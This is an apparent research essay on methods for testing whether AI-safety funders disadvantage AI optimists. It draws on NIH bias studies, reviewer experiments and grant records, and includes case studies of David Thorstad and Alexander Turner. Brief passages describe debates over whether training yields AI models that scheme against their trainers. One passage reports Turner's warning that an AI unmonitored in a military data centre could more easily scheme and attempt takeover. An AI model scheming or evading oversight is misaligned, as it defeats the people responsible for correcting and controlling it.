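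A survey could learn more by making it safe to answer honestly. In a method called randomised response, each person privately flips a coin before answering a question such as "Have you hidden doubts about AI risk for fear of losing funding?" People who get heads answer yes whatever the truth is, and people who get tails answer honestly, so a yes doesn't prove that someone has hidden doubts. If *y* is the share who answer yes and *t* the share who have hidden doubts, then *y* = ½ + ½*t*, so *t* = 2*y* − 1. If 56% say yes, an estimated 12% have hidden doubts.

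The coin protects people but makes the estimate less precise. With 400 answers, that 12% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The survey would also have to reach people who never applied, or it would miss those most affected by fear. It would measure only the fear, so finding out whether funders punish doubters requires evidence of how they treat applicants whose doubts they know about.

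### Manifund's unfunded proposals

Manifund publishes even the proposals that nobody funds, so an analyst can count its applicants as well as its grantees. One user who looked through the open proposals estimated that about two thirds had no funding and around half of the rest had only part of the amount requested. The user counted by eye and left out closed proposals, which would better show final results.

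A proposal on Manifund can go unfunded without anyone having refused it. At most funders, someone who can approve a grant reads each application, at least briefly. Manifund had only 13 regrantors in 2025, who gave away $2 million, according to its *Regranting in 2026* (2026), and they may never open a given proposal. Many also make most of their grants late in the year, when their budgets are about to expire, so a proposal posted in March can sit for months for reasons unrelated to its merits. An analyst should therefore treat comments or questions from a regrantor as a sign that somebody considered the proposal, and report results for those proposals separately.

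The pool of applicants is also unusual. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, one regrantor describes looking for grants that other funders might miss because they were too small or too politically difficult. Regrantors also bring in projects themselves, and Manifund observed early on that they tend to find more opportunities when they have bigger budgets. Optimists whom other funders have turned down may therefore be overrepresented, though those who don't want their views or failures made public will stay away.

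An analyst could code each proposer's views to the standard already described, then compare how often optimists and others received money, and what fraction of their request they raised, among proposals of similar size, topic and date. This would also give a direct count of optimists in at least one applicant pool, which no grant list can provide.

The sample would probably be small. Suppose the site had 700 proposals, a third of them funded, and that 35 came from optimists. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 16 percentage points between the funding rates of optimists and other applicants. The study would have a reasonable chance of detecting a funder that halved optimists' success rate but would miss a milder bias.

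Regrantors can be compared with one another because they can all see the same proposals, so differences in the quality of the pool can't explain why one backs more optimists than another. If regrantors who think catastrophe unlikely often funded optimists whose proposals had been read but not funded by regrantors more worried about it, the regrantors' own views would probably be affecting their decisions. The comparison couldn't establish who had judged better, and with 13 regrantors, a single generous one could produce the finding.

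Findings from Manifund would not transfer directly to Coefficient Giving, whose grants are far larger and pass through salaried staff and senior review. If optimists did as well as other applicants on Manifund, critics could fairly reply that it is the wrong place to look for bias. The unfunded proposals would be more useful for showing what optimists ask for when they apply. Finding almost none from optimists would support the motivation gap, while finding dozens of good ones would make it harder for a larger funder to argue that such proposals don't exist.

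## What studies with complete application files have found

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, keeps both funded and rejected applications and asks applicants for their race. Researchers have used these files to study whether one group of applicants gets less money than it should, a charge much like the one against safety-aligned funders. The methodological problems are very similar, although an applicant's opinion about AI can sometimes be a legitimate factor in a grant decision and race never can.

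### Race and topic at the NIH

Donna Ginther, Raynard Kington and their colleagues examined 83,188 applications for the R01, the NIH's standard research grant (reported in Kaiser 2011). Black scientists submitted 1,149 of them and won 185 grants. At white applicants' success rate, they would have won 337. A published list of grants would have included the 185 awards but would not have shown the shortfall of 152.

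NIH success rates were about 16% for Black applicants and 29% for white ones. When Ginther's team compared applicants with similar education, employers, earlier grants and publications, the gap shrank only from 13 percentage points to about 10. The NIH funded applications with the same scores at the same rate regardless of race, so the gap arose earlier, when reviewers decided which applications to score and how highly.

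The files also weakened the evidence for one apparent bias. Asian applicants were about 4 percentage points less likely than white applicants to win a grant, but the gap was half as large and not statistically significant among applicants who had been US citizens when they finished their doctorates.

The cause of the remaining 10-point gap was uncertain because the team had no measure of a proposal's quality apart from the reviewers' scores. Ginther, Basner and colleagues (2018), in *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards*, later took fuller publication records from 2,397 biographical sketches, and accounting for these narrowed the gap. But adjusting for an applicant's record can also hide bias. If funders awarded earlier grants unfairly, comparing only applicants with equal numbers of earlier grants hides some of that unfairness.

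*Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) followed 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 through six steps, including the applicant's choice of subject. A computer program sorted the applications into 150 topics by their wording. Success rates ranged from 7.5% for a topic about ovaries and fertility to 28.7% for one about smell. Black scientists more often proposed work on health disparities and prevention. Eight topics accounted for 37.5% of their applications. Six of the eight had success rates well below average, and white applicants also did worse in those topics.

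NIH reviewers discuss only about the top half of applications. Among those discussed, accounting for topic reduced the racial gap in awards from 3.2 percentage points to 2.5, or by 21%. But Black applicants were also less likely to have their applications discussed, and accounting for topic reduced that gap only from 8.6 points to 8.2. The paper's headline figure of "over 20%" therefore applies only to the smaller gap, in awards after discussion.

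This is the most useful result from the NIH files for studying AI optimists. Two funders could have the same funding gap between optimists and other applicants for different reasons. One might mark optimists down whatever they propose, while the other treats everyone alike within each subject but spends little on the subjects optimists tend to study. Comparing applicants within each subject would distinguish the two, because only the first funder would still show a gap.

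The comparison can't show whether the funder ranks the subjects fairly. The funder's mission may justify the ranking, but in AI, unlike at the NIH, some subjects are close to being opinions. Hardly anyone except an optimist would propose a project on why catastrophe is unlikely. If a funder refused every such project, a comparison within subjects would find no gap, because that subject would have no worried applicants to compare with the optimists. An auditor should therefore report the gap with and without an adjustment for subject, and separately list refusals of work that would have tested the funder's premises.

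Hoppe and colleagues suspected that reviewers preferred some topics to others. A reanalysis led by one of their co-authors pointed instead to differences in funding rates among the NIH's 24 grant-making institutes and centers. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) examined 96,697 first-time applications and which institute or center received each one. These bodies have separate budgets, and the share of applications they funded ranged from 6% to 15%.

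Fifteen topics accounted for half of the Black scientists' applications. Reviewers discussed 47.2% of all applications on those topics and 45.8% of the rest, and they gave the two groups similar scores. The 15 topics still had a slightly lower success rate, 8.2% against 8.8%, mainly because their applications went to institutes that could fund a smaller share of what they received. Once Lauer and colleagues allowed for this, topic made no difference. A safety-aligned funder would produce the same pattern if optimists' proposals went mostly to a programme with a small budget. Training reviewers to be more open-minded would not help in that case, and the funder would have to move money between programmes.

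### Experiments on reviewers

Application files always leave some doubt about whether two groups' proposals were equally good. An experimenter can remove that doubt by giving reviewers versions of the same work that differ in only one way.

The experiment closest to the charge against AI funders is Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977). Mahoney asked 75 referees of a behaviourist psychology journal to review a short paper, and 67 did. The paper described an invented study of whether children lose interest in an activity once adults stop rewarding them for it, which behaviourists generally denied. Every referee read the same introduction and methods. In one version the rewarded children ended up the most interested, and in another Mahoney swapped the labels on the graph so that they ended up the least interested. Other referees received ambiguous results or none.

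| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Results agreed with behaviourism | Results clashed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The methods were identical, although referees rated them very differently. The paper also contained an accidental mistake, a claim that eight children had been divided into three equal groups. Of the referees who read results they liked, 25% noticed it, compared with 71% of those who read results they disliked. People seem to look harder for faults in a conclusion they dislike, and the faults they find can be real. A refusal that lists real errors therefore does not prove that the reviewer would have caught the same errors in a proposal they liked more.

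Mahoney's groups had only about 13 referees each, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. He inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, and he recruited no critics of behaviourism, so he couldn't tell whether referees disliked the clash with their theory or something else about the result. Some extra scrutiny of a surprising finding is also reasonable. Referees who read the same version barely agreed about its methods, scoring 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, though they had predicted 0.69.

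EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a larger trial, in which 210 reviewers for two medical journals read one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. The reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect and gave its methods lower scores. This preference for positive results, whatever the reviewer believes, can't fully explain Mahoney's finding, because his unwelcome version also reported a clear effect, in the opposite direction.

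Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, tested whether an applicant's apparent race or gender affected reviewers' judgments. They took 48 real NIH proposals and made four versions of each, with invented names suggesting a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman. Each of 412 scientists reviewed three proposals. The names made little or no difference, and Forscher and colleagues concluded that any bias must have been negligible.

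This experiment is good evidence about the first round of written reviews, but it left out the later discussion among reviewers. The NIH had also already funded all 48 proposals, according to The Scientist's *Study finds no race or gender bias in grant peer review*, and bias may affect a borderline proposal more than a strong one. William Cox, who worked on the experiment, pointed out in UW–Madison's *Study* that bias is less likely when people have plenty of information, take their time and must answer for their judgement. A grantmaker who skims a one-page form to decide whether to reply works under very different conditions.

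In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to unaltered proposals. A US medical school had received 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 experienced researchers scored 15 of them from 1 to 10 without seeing the applicants' names, for a total of 2,130 scores. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Because the assignment was random, the reviewers' expertise must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more of a proposal's faults.

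They also found a penalty for novelty, which they measured by counting pairs of subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than otherwise similar proposals with the least novelty. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

The evidence for this penalty is weaker because novelty can't be assigned at random. It rests on 689 scores, all for proposals from the school's own university, and on adjustments for topic, length and the author's record. Without these adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, small enough to be chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjusted figure is more accurate, but accept that very novel ideas may really turn out worse on average. If the penalty is real, it could affect optimists who apply to safety-aligned funders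 because few proposals in the field start from their assumptions, even if no reviewer minds their optimism.

### When the records hide the bias

Having every application doesn't help much if an unfair decision determined who could apply. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) explains this problem using police records, which cover the people officers stop but not the people they see and leave alone. If officers stop minority civilians on weaker grounds, the white people in the records will tend to be more threatening than the minority civilians. Officers could then use force equally often against both groups in the records while treating minorities worse.

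In data from New York, an analysis that ignored this problem would give an estimate that 10% of uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory. Knox and colleagues estimated 39%. Their method requires an assumption about how many stops were biased. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo later published a correction, *Corrigendum*, involving that assumption in their separate estimates for the two groups. It is therefore more certain that accounting for the problem raises the estimate than exactly how much it does.

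A grantmaker that finds most of its grantees itself can create the same kind of record. Suppose optimists and worried researchers each include 20 excellent people and 30 good ones. Staff invite proposals from all 50 worried researchers, but only from the 20 excellent optimists. The funder then accepts 90% of the excellent worried researchers and 30% of the good ones, for 27 grants from 50 proposals, or 54%. It accepts 12 of the 20 optimists, or 60%. The files seem to show a slight preference for optimists, although the funder invited fewer of them and accepted excellent optimists less often than excellent worried researchers.

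An auditor with a trustworthy measure of quality could find the bias in acceptances by comparing excellent applicants, since the funder accepted 60% of one group and 90% of the other. The auditor would need to know whom the staff had considered but not invited to find the bias in invitations.

### Judging funders by their grantees' results

Critics who can't see rejected applications may try to judge a funder by its grantees' work. If funded optimists do better work than other grantees, this suggests that the funder held them to a higher standard. Hoppe and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the NIH topics with the lowest success rates typically produced more influential papers than those with the highest. They took this as evidence that reviewers' preferences among topics did not reflect the quality of the results.

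A funder's standard determines how good its weakest funded proposals are, but the average quality of each group's funded proposals also depends on how many outstanding ones that group sent. The average can therefore be far above the standard. For example, one hypothetical funder might fund every project worth at least 10 points, while another requires 15 points from optimists and 10 from everyone else.

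| Funder | Optimists' funded projects | Average | Others' funded projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard for all | 10 worth 30 points, 10 worth 10 | 20 | 20 worth 30 points, 80 worth 10 | 14 |
| Higher standard for optimists | 20 worth 16 points | 16 | 50 worth 30 points, 50 worth 10 | 20 |

The first funder holds both groups to the same standard, while the second holds optimists to a higher one. At the first, the weakest funded projects are worth 10 points in both groups. At the second, they are worth 16 points for optimists and 10 for others. Comparing averages instead would wrongly suggest that the first funder is hard on optimists and the second is generous to them.

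An auditor should therefore compare the results of projects that only just won funding, and needs the reviewers' scores to find them. Those scores are a rough guide to how well a project will do. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* describes a study of more than 130,000 NIH grants in which projects with better scores tended to have better results. Hoppe and colleagues, citing a reanalysis of earlier data, reply that scores account for only about 1% of the variation in the number and influence of the papers a grant produces. Both findings can be right, because a very large sample can reveal a very weak relationship. A funder could get better evidence by choosing at random among its borderline proposals and following both the funded and the rejected ones for several years.

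Someone would still have to decide what counts as a good result. Hoppe and colleagues warn against treating citations as a measure of quality. The risk of misjudging quality is greater in a field where most readers are worried about AI, because they may cite an optimist's paper less often than an equally good one that shares their concerns.

### Tests on AI optimists

Each of these designs could be adapted to a safety-aligned funder.

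| Design | What the funder would share | What would change in the proposals | Evidence of bias | Evidence against bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the files, as at the NIH | Every application with its date, subject, scores and outcome, and a list of people staff considered inviting | Nothing | Optimists do worse than others with proposals of similar subject, date and quality | Similar rates at every step, including invitation |
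| Altered applicant, as in Forscher | Past proposals, with the applicants' consent, and reviewers' time | The applicant's stated view of AI risk | The optimist's version scores lower | Nearly equal scores, with a small margin of error |
| Altered result, as in Mahoney | Reviewers' time | Whether early results are reassuring or alarming | Worried reviewers find more faults in the reassuring version, and optimistic reviewers don't | Worried reviewers find the same faults in both versions |
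| Random reviewers, as in Boudreau | Scores and each reviewer's own view of AI risk | Nothing | Worried reviewers mark down optimists' proposals in particular | Both kinds of reviewer rank the proposals alike |

The most direct test of prejudice would be to change only the applicant's stated view of AI. An experimenter could add a sentence to a real proposal for interpretability tools in which the applicant puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. The plan, budget and track record would stay the same, and each reviewer would see only one version of any proposal. Changing the applicant's name would not be enough, because an invented name doesn't reveal a view of AI. The project's value would have to be independent of the applicant's opinion, or a lower score could be a fair judgement of mission fit.

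At least three other versions would be useful. In one, the applicant would put the chance at 20%, close to what many of the funder's staff believe. In another, the applicant would give no opinion, which would show whether reviewers penalise optimism or reward agreement. In the third, the applicant would put the chance at 95%, which would show whether reviewers dislike optimism or any unusual view. Reviewers should also say how likely the applicant is to finish the work and keep to the subject, since a funder may defend a lower score on those grounds.

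Reviewers disagree so much that a small experiment would prove little. After Boudreau and colleagues removed the differences between proposals and between reviewers, their scores still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. An experimenter would therefore need about 180 reviews of each version of a proposal to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point penalty. Thirty reviewers who each read 12 proposals could compare two versions, and four versions would take twice as many reviews. The experimenter should also decide in advance how small a penalty would be harmless. In a model of NIH review that Hoppe and colleagues cite, a drop of three quarters of a point on a nine-point scale was enough to bias funding substantially. A study that could miss a penalty of that size would not show that a funder is unbiased, even if it found no difference.

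In a small field, reviewers may recognise a proposal or suspect that they are part of an experiment. Forscher's team told reviewers not to look up the references, in case they revealed the real applicant. A funder could warn its reviewers that it will alter some of the year's proposals, without saying which ones. This would avoid most of the deception that annoyed some of Mahoney's referees, but reviewers who know they might be tested may behave better than usual.

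A funder could also hide applicants' identities from its reviewers and see whether optimists then do better. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* describes an award for young scientists that has hidden identities in its first round since 2021, which reduced the advantage of applicants from prestigious institutions. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) describes an NIH experiment that hid identities on 1,200 applications. Reviewers identified applicants less often, but still sometimes guessed correctly. AI safety is a far smaller field than medicine, so its reviewers would probably guess correctly more often, and an optimist's reasoning might reveal their opinion anyway.

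Randomly assigning reviewers to proposals would be the cheapest test, since the funder needs reviews anyway and no proposal has to change. The funder would need enough optimistic reviewers and might have to hire them from outside. The test would show whether a reviewer's view of AI affects optimists' chances, but not which reviewers were right about the proposals.

No test of these kinds on AI optimists, or detailed plan for one, appears to have been published by December 2026. Open Philanthropy's essay contest had no matched essays to compare, so it was not such a test.

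Outside researchers could start studying funder bias without a funder's help, because universities keep copies of their own staff's proposals. In *Award rate inequities in biomedical research* (2022), Zimmermann, Klavans and colleagues compared success rates by race across several kinds of funder, using 14,263 proposals from the University of Michigan Medical School. A few universities with large AI departments could pool their records and ask the applicants, in confidence, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The records would include refusals from both safety-aligned and other funders, so researchers could check whether optimists do worse only with safety-aligned ones. This approach would miss independent researchers, small nonprofits and people who never applied.

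## Support that arrives as a salary

Many people paid with money from safety-aligned funders have never applied to one. They applied for a job or fellowship at an organisation that had a grant. They would not appear in a funder's files on refused proposals, and its grant records list their employer instead.

### From grant to payroll

An organisation pools a general support grant with its other income and pays salaries, rent and everything else from the total. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024) is a single entry for $2.1 million. It covers a research group's programmes on animal welfare, global health, surveys and existential security, among others, as well as an AI policy institute. If the group spent 70% of the money on staff who cost $140,000 a year each (both figures are invented), the grant would pay for ten and a half years of work by people in different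 teams, who may hold very different opinions about AI.

An analyst can estimate a funder's share of each salary by assuming that it equals the funder's share of the organization's whole budget. This also works when money passes through intermediaries. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). That year the fund gave Alexander Turner $31,500 to supplement his pay as a research fellow at a Berkeley laboratory. On this assumption, about $14,000 of the supplement came from Open Philanthropy, although its own list of grants would show at most a grant to the fund.

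Some people get part of their pay from a grant in their own name and part from an employer. The fund gave another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half. A search of grants for her name would find only the fund's half.

Several people make decisions between the funder's payment and an individual's pay, and any of them could take the individual's views into account.

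| Step | Who decides | How a view on AI risk could count |
|---|---|---|
| A funder supports an organisation | The funder's staff and donors | They judge the leaders and the plan, often before the organisation has hired anyone with the money |
| The organisation fills a post | A hiring panel | It reads candidates' work and interviews them, and its advertisement may already have put doubters off |
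| A programme chooses fellows | Mentors or programme staff | They may prefer people who share their outlook |
| A regrantor makes smaller grants | Fund managers | They read the person's own plan |
| The funder considers a renewal | The funder's staff and donors | They can now read what the employees have published |

Small preferences at successive steps multiply. Suppose an optimist needs a fellowship, then a job and then a grant of her own to establish herself in the field. If she is 80% as likely to succeed at each step as an equally good candidate who is worried about AI, she is 51% as likely to succeed at all three. An auditor who examined only one step would find a 20% gap and miss most of the effect.

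Who selects the candidates can also matter more than who funds the programme. MATS, which pairs junior researchers with mentors, received $316,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in June 2022. Evan Hubinger, whose arguments about deceptive AI Turner has since attacked, was one of its seven mentors at the time. By November 2023, according to his website, TurnTrout, Turner was leading a MATS team and inviting people to apply to work with him. Turner might have been more receptive than Hubinger to a candidate who doubted that AI models would deceive their trainers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $639,000 for MATS but doesn't name its mentors or fellows.

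### David Thorstad at Oxford

David Thorstad, the philosopher who objected to the judges of Open Philanthropy's essay contest, argues that effective altruists exaggerate the risk of existential catastrophe, especially from AI. He has written against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. In October 2025 he said on the podcast Into AI Safety that he thinks existential risk is "a lot lower than people think it is". That makes him a sceptic and probably an optimist, though he gave no probability.

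David Thorstad was a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute from July 2020 to August 2023, according to his CV. The institute studied how people can do the most good, and Open Philanthropy supported it before, during and after his time there.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 over five years | General support, to hire three early-career fellows | Open Philanthropy |
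| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | General support, to hire more early-career fellows | Good Ventures |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 over four years | General support | Good Ventures |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 over two years | General support | Good Ventures |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Operating costs | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Operating costs | Good Ventures |

The five grants made before Thorstad left total about $14.5 million, and none of the entries names him. He started three months after the April 2020 grant, which was for posts like his. The 2018 grant was also for such posts, so the entries can't show which grant paid for his. Thorstad told the podcast that effective altruists' money was the main funding for his post.

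The institute does not seem to have hired him as a critic of AI risk. In the Blog of the APA's *APA Member Interview* (2020), published three months after he started, he said he studied how people with limited time and ability should reason and gather evidence. He began working on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, because it was part of the job. He didn't want to answer the more extreme worries about AI until around 2021. Open Philanthropy could hardly have known in 2020 that it was helping to pay for a critic. It kept funding the institute in 2022 and 2023, while he was developing his criticisms, so having one critic on the staff evidently didn't lead it to withdraw support.

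A search for Thorstad's own name finds much less money. In *Reflective altruism*, a request on Manifund, he asked for help with the costs of a blog, including about $550 a year for web hosting, Twitter and text-to-speech software. He received $2,000. An analyst who relied on named grants would count the $2,000 and miss three years of salary.

### An unnamed grant in 2025

Thorstad moved to Vanderbilt University in August 2023. In the October 2025 interview, he said he was on a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and had previously received money from Open Philanthropy. His name does not appear on the fund's 2025 list. The 2024 list has a row for $38,000 to Vanderbilt University, with "General support" as the purpose and no person named.

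That is probably his grant, but the list can't confirm it. Thorstad is also a research affiliate of the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University, according to MINT Lab's *David Thorstad*, and the fund recommends $32,000 for the lab in the same list. Other rows name the researcher. For example, the fund's $365,000 for the University of California at Berkeley is for "General support of Prof. Emma Pierson". An analyst could therefore identify Pierson as a recipient from the list alone, but would need an interview to identify Thorstad.

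If the Vanderbilt row is Thorstad's, the fund's fairness panel proposed the entire amount and its main panel proposed nothing. That would fit the fund's policy of backing projects that excite at least one evaluator. Thorstad thinks he received his grants because effective altruists know they could be wrong and are unusually willing to listen to critics, although he thinks it is very hard for any group to avoid becoming an echo chamber.

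### Alexander Turner

Between 2020 and 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund approved five grants, totaling about $427,000, for Turner or a team he led. More than half of the total was a $220,000 grant for a year's stipend. Oliver Habryka supported that grant despite his doubts about Turner's research direction. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues noted in mid-2023 that the fund had not yet paid it. Turner was working at Google DeepMind by November, so he may not have received the full amount.

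Turner published an essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, on 5 March 2024. He mainly disputed a popular argument that training will probably produce an AI that schemes against its trainers, because far more possible models would scheme than behave well. Turner replied that, by the same reasoning, neural networks could only memorise their training examples, because far more possible networks do that than learn a general rule. Yet real networks often learn the rule. He wrote on TurnTrout that he had discarded such arguments and was "now more optimistic".

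However, Turner said he was not arguing that alignment is easy, and he excluded AI that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. He also listed dangers that worried him, including people turning AI models into autonomous agents and governments misusing them. He is sceptical of one route to catastrophe, but the essay doesn't establish that he thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

His earlier grants are even harder to classify. The first, in 2020, funded his research on when and why AI designs would seek power, which is a central part of the case for worrying about AI. In the 2024 essay he regretted spending thousands of hours on proofs about power-seeking. An analyst who applied his 2024 views to the 2020 grant would count money for research into the danger as money for a sceptic.

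In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner said he resigned because Google had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He also warned that an AI could more easily scheme and try to take over if it ran in a military data centre where nobody trained to spot deception reads its reasoning. This warning is compatible with the 2024 essay, which was about whether ordinary training produces schemers by accident. But a coder who read only the 2026 essay would probably class him as worried.

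### Safety staff at AI companies

Google paid Turner's salary when he published his doubts, so no charitable funder's list would have included it. Leading AI companies employ many safety researchers but don't publish a list of those hires or a comparable total for their cost.

The philanthropic side is easier to estimate. Jacob Haimes, who hosts Into AI Safety, put philanthropic spending on AI safety at about $180 million in 2024. He had raised an earlier estimate of $111 million after finding that Open Philanthropy listed groups such as MATS under another heading. Coefficient Giving's public entries for 2025 alone come to about $400 million. To use an invented figure, if a safety researcher at a company costs $1 million a year in pay, shares and overheads, 400 of them would cost as much. Computing power for their experiments would add to the companies' spending. Private investment in AI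 is a poor guide to what companies spend on safety, because it pays for everything AI start-ups do. Haimes compared it with philanthropy and found it was more than 800 times as large, at about $150 billion in 2024.

Hiring by companies also affects who remains a grantee. The Long-Term Future Fund has often offered researchers about 70% of what they could earn in industry, so moving to a company at the full rate would raise their pay by about 43%. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong moral reason to refuse such a job that an optimist lacks. If optimists therefore leave for companies more often, their share of grantees will fall even if every funder treats them fairly.

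Companies may also favor certain opinions, since they benefit from employing people who believe their products can be made safe. Outsiders cannot measure this without a list of hires and applicants. A useful study would compare what researchers published before and after they moved from grants to company salaries. If many became openly optimistic soon after moving, they might have been hiding their views from funders, although they might also have changed their minds or adapted to a new employer.

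### Finding the people on a payroll

A researcher's CV is often the best place to start because it lists employers and dates. Staff pages are useful too, but many list unpaid associates beside employees, and organisations often remove people who have left. The Global Priorities Institute's publication list is more helpful because it marks authors who were on its staff with one symbol and research affiliates with another, though it leaves out employees who published nothing.

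An affiliation doesn't prove that someone received a salary. Robin Hanson writes in *Robin D. Hanson* that he was a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, but he doesn't say whether the institute paid him. An analyst who assumed that it did might count a sceptic as an employee of an organisation that gave him only a title.

Academic papers often include a funding statement. Authors usually name the grants they hold personally, but they may not know or mention who funds their employer's general budget. Much of the debate about AI risk also takes place in blog and forum posts, which seldom include a funding statement. Fellowship programmes sometimes publish their fellows' names, which lets an analyst connect a grant to individuals. Those lists omit rejected applicants and may omit fellows who asked for privacy.

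Of these sources, only US charities' tax returns give salaries, and they cover few people. A charity must list its directors, officers and key employees, plus the five highest-paid of its other employees who earn more than $100,000, so a junior researcher will rarely appear. The return for a large university such as Vanderbilt won't normally list an assistant professor, and Oxford, as a British university, doesn't report its staff this way. If a project operates through a host charity, any salaries reported for its staff would be in the host's return. At least four AI projects on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 list have Ashgro as their host charity.

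### Doubters who were hired and doubters who were not

Thorstad's time at Oxford and Turner's early grants show that people can develop doubts while safety-aligned funders support them. They don't show that anyone knowingly chose a doubter, since neither man had published his main criticisms when the support began. Thorstad's grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is better evidence of that, because he was a well-known critic by then, but it is harder to find in the records.

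Like the named grantees, these cases show that doubters can get funded, but not how many were turned away. Rejected applicants are even harder to count for jobs than for grants because the employer holds the job applications. Even an auditor with full access to the funder's files couldn't calculate doubters' success rate.

A funder may also know little about what employees think and have little control over it. It often awards a grant before the organisation has chosen the staff, as with the researchers EleutherAI hired to work with Nora Belrose. Universities also make their own appointments. Staff can change their minds or leave for work the funder would never have supported, as some of Epoch AI's researchers did when they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs.

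The funder's main source of influence is the next grant. An organisation that depends on one donor may avoid hiring people who would embarrass it, even if the donor has never asked it to. Thorstad worries about this on a larger scale, and told Into AI Safety that when very large funders enter a small academic field, everybody starts saying what those funders want to hear. He held a grant from one of those funders at the time, and he gave no example of a grantee who had changed position for money.

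In the same interview he declined to give his opinion of an agreement that the Trump administration had offered his employer, Vanderbilt, because he did not yet have tenure. Yet he was willing to criticise his funders in public. Anyone surveying people on grant-funded salaries about self-censorship should therefore ask whether they fear the funder, the employer or someone else.

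## Money for optimists from industry, investors and other donors

AI optimists can also seek money from people who are not motivated by preventing a catastrophe. AI companies pay high salaries, investors back start-ups, and technology executives spend heavily on politics. If optimists can easily get this money for the same work, a refusal from a safety-aligned funder may do them little harm.

### Companies, investors and other donors

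Most jobs at AI companies are outside the safety teams, and an optimist can do them without anyone asking how dangerous AI is. Optimists who would rather start a company can seek funding from investors, who have far more money than safety philanthropists. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) listed 27 deals worth about $4 billion in the week ending 14 November 2026. That is ten times the total on Coefficient Giving's public AI safety lists for all of 2025, although the deals cover every kind of start-up.

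Some of the investment goes to work that AI researchers are well placed to do. Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke Labs had raised $40 million. The company builds simulated environments for training and testing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and its backers include insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Other philanthropists are harder to classify. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, made 27 grants worth about $10 million for AI safety research in 2025 and may give $20 million in 2026. Its wider AI programme focuses more on useful applications and faster progress. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but may give about $250 million in 2026. It is interested in biological and computer security, the safety of AI models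 and AI's effects on young people. An optimist could work on most of these subjects with conviction. But both funders support some safety work, so an analyst has to decide whether to count them as safety-aligned funders or as alternatives to them.

Emergent Ventures, which the economist Tyler Cowen runs at George Mason University, makes small grants to individuals in many fields. The Cosmos Institute supports philosophers and programmers who want AI to strengthen people's independence. Neither is organised around catastrophic risk, so optimists don't have to explain how their work would reduce it. Their grants are usually too small to cover several years' salary. Public funders such as the National Science Foundation can pay for longer projects, but mostly through universities, which excludes many of the independent researchers the Long-Term Future Fund used to support.

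### Political money

Leading the Future, the largest political network on the industry's side, wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws on AI. It consists mainly of super PACs, American committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates.

Its main committee raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to the filing that NOTUS reported. By 31 March 2026 the total had reached $75.54 million, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists the donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. These four donors gave more than 99% of that total.

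The network claimed a much larger total, more than $140 million including affiliated groups, in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By March the main committee had sent $20 million to two affiliates, so adding up every committee's income would count that money twice. Regranting causes the same double counting in grant lists. By early June the main committee had reported no direct spending on races, because its affiliates do that spending.

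Meta put $65 million into its own committees but got $25 million of it back in July and August 2026. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) cites the New York Times for these figures and adds that Greg Brockman had reportedly cancelled a further $25 million gift to Leading the Future.

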